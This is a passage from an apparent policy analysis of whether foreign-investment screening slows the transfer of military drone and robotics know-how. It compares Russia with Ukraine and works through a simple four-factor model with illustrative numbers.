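These ratings are judgements based on the cases, not measurements. The tacit knowledge argument is strongest in the last row, but screening can add little there. No Western government would let a Chinese state company buy the maker of a stealth drone, and secrecy rules and arms export controls would apply even without a screening law. At the other end of the table, an army can manage without acquiring a company. Screening should therefore matter most in the middle, for companies such as Milrem or the Manchester chip designers,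 which have skills that are hard to reproduce but may have few or no defence contracts.

### Comparing Russia with Ukraine

Russia has not fallen well behind Ukraine in small-drone autonomy, which suggests that access to foreign companies is not essential to developing it. Since 2022 Russian buyers have had almost no chance of acquiring a Western technology company, while Ukraine has had Western money, engineers and equipment. Yet both countries went from trials to widespread use of machine vision within roughly the same two years, and Russia may have been first to use a drone that selects its own targets.

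This is only a rough comparison. Both armies had an urgent reason to defeat jamming, and each could study the other's wrecks. Russia also had good programmers and a supply of smuggled chips. A country at peace without those advantages might be slowed more by lacking access to the foreign companies. But investment screening is very unlikely to have held back Russia's small drones by more than a few months, since Russia managed without the companies that screening protects.

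The comparison is less useful for China, because its drone industry was strong before Western countries tightened their laws, and no similar country kept free access to Western companies afterwards. Outsiders would not know if screening had delayed a Chinese swarm program or ground robot by two years, because they never saw the original schedule.

### A simple model

The argument about how much screening slows the spread of know-how comes down to four quantities:

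- *s* is the share of know-how that would reach the foreign army through ownership of companies if nobody screened investments.
- *c* is the share of that know-how that review catches, including deals that investors drop because they expect a refusal.
- *r* is the share of the caught transfer that remedies actually prevent.
- *u* is the share of the prevented transfer that arrives by another route.

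Screening then reduces the total transfer by *s* × *c* × *r* × (1 − *u*). The table shows two cases, each starting with 100 units of know-how. The inputs are invented and serve only to show how the factors combine.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Would move through ownership (*s*) | 20 units (0.2) | 60 units (0.6) |
| Caught by review (*c*) | 10 units (0.5) | 48 units (0.8) |
| Prevented by remedies (*r*) | 6 units (0.6) | 38.4 units (0.8) |
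| Arrives by another route (*u*) | 3 units (0.5) | 7.7 units (0.2) |
| Total reduction | 3 units, or 3% | 30.7 units, or about 31% |

In the low case, officials catch half of the relevant transfers and their remedies mostly work, but screening reduces the transfer of know-how by only 3 per cent because the losses at each step multiply. Only a fifth of the know-how would have moved through ownership, so screening could not reduce the transfer by more than 20 per cent even if it were perfect and no other routes were available.

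The high case is about ten times better, and the largest part of the difference comes from *s*, which is three times as large. Screening officials have no influence over *s*, which depends on how the foreign army would otherwise learn. The same law can therefore be very effective against one country and almost useless against another.

For small attack drones, the histories of Russia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine suggest that *s* is below the low case of 0.2. For the UAE's ground robots, it could be above 0.6 because EDGE bought control of the company that makes them. The patent study by Akcigit and colleagues suggests that investors learn from start-ups, but it does not show what share of their knowledge comes from investing.

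The value of *c* depends on the size of the stake. Officials probably catch most attempts by Chinese companies to take over American or British defence technology firms. They catch far fewer small investments, especially in the United States when the software is not on a control list. Even a majority purchase can go unnoticed for two years, as the purchase of Alpi did. For EDGE's purchase of Milrem, *c* was zero because Estonia's screening law was not yet in force.

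Remedies vary even more. In the Manta and Manchester cases, where governments acted early, *r* was probably close to 1. It was lower for Alpi, and very low for the data TuSimple sent to Foton before its deadline. A single average for *r* would hide these differences.

The evidence on *u* is least encouraging for small drones, because free software, Chinese parts and combat testing could probably replace most of what a blocked buyer would have learned. For a team that builds walking robots or unusual sensors, *u* might be 0.2 in the first few years. *u* also rises over time, as engineers change jobs and rivals catch up. If *u* in the high case rose from 0.2 to 0.8 over ten years, the reduction would shrink from 31 to about 8 per cent, and screening would have achieved little more than a delay.

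The model also measures know-how by quantity, although some pieces matter far more than others. An army with 97 per cent of what it needs may work out the rest in a week, but if the missing 3 per cent is experience in making a robot's sensors survive vibration and mud, fielding the robot may take years.
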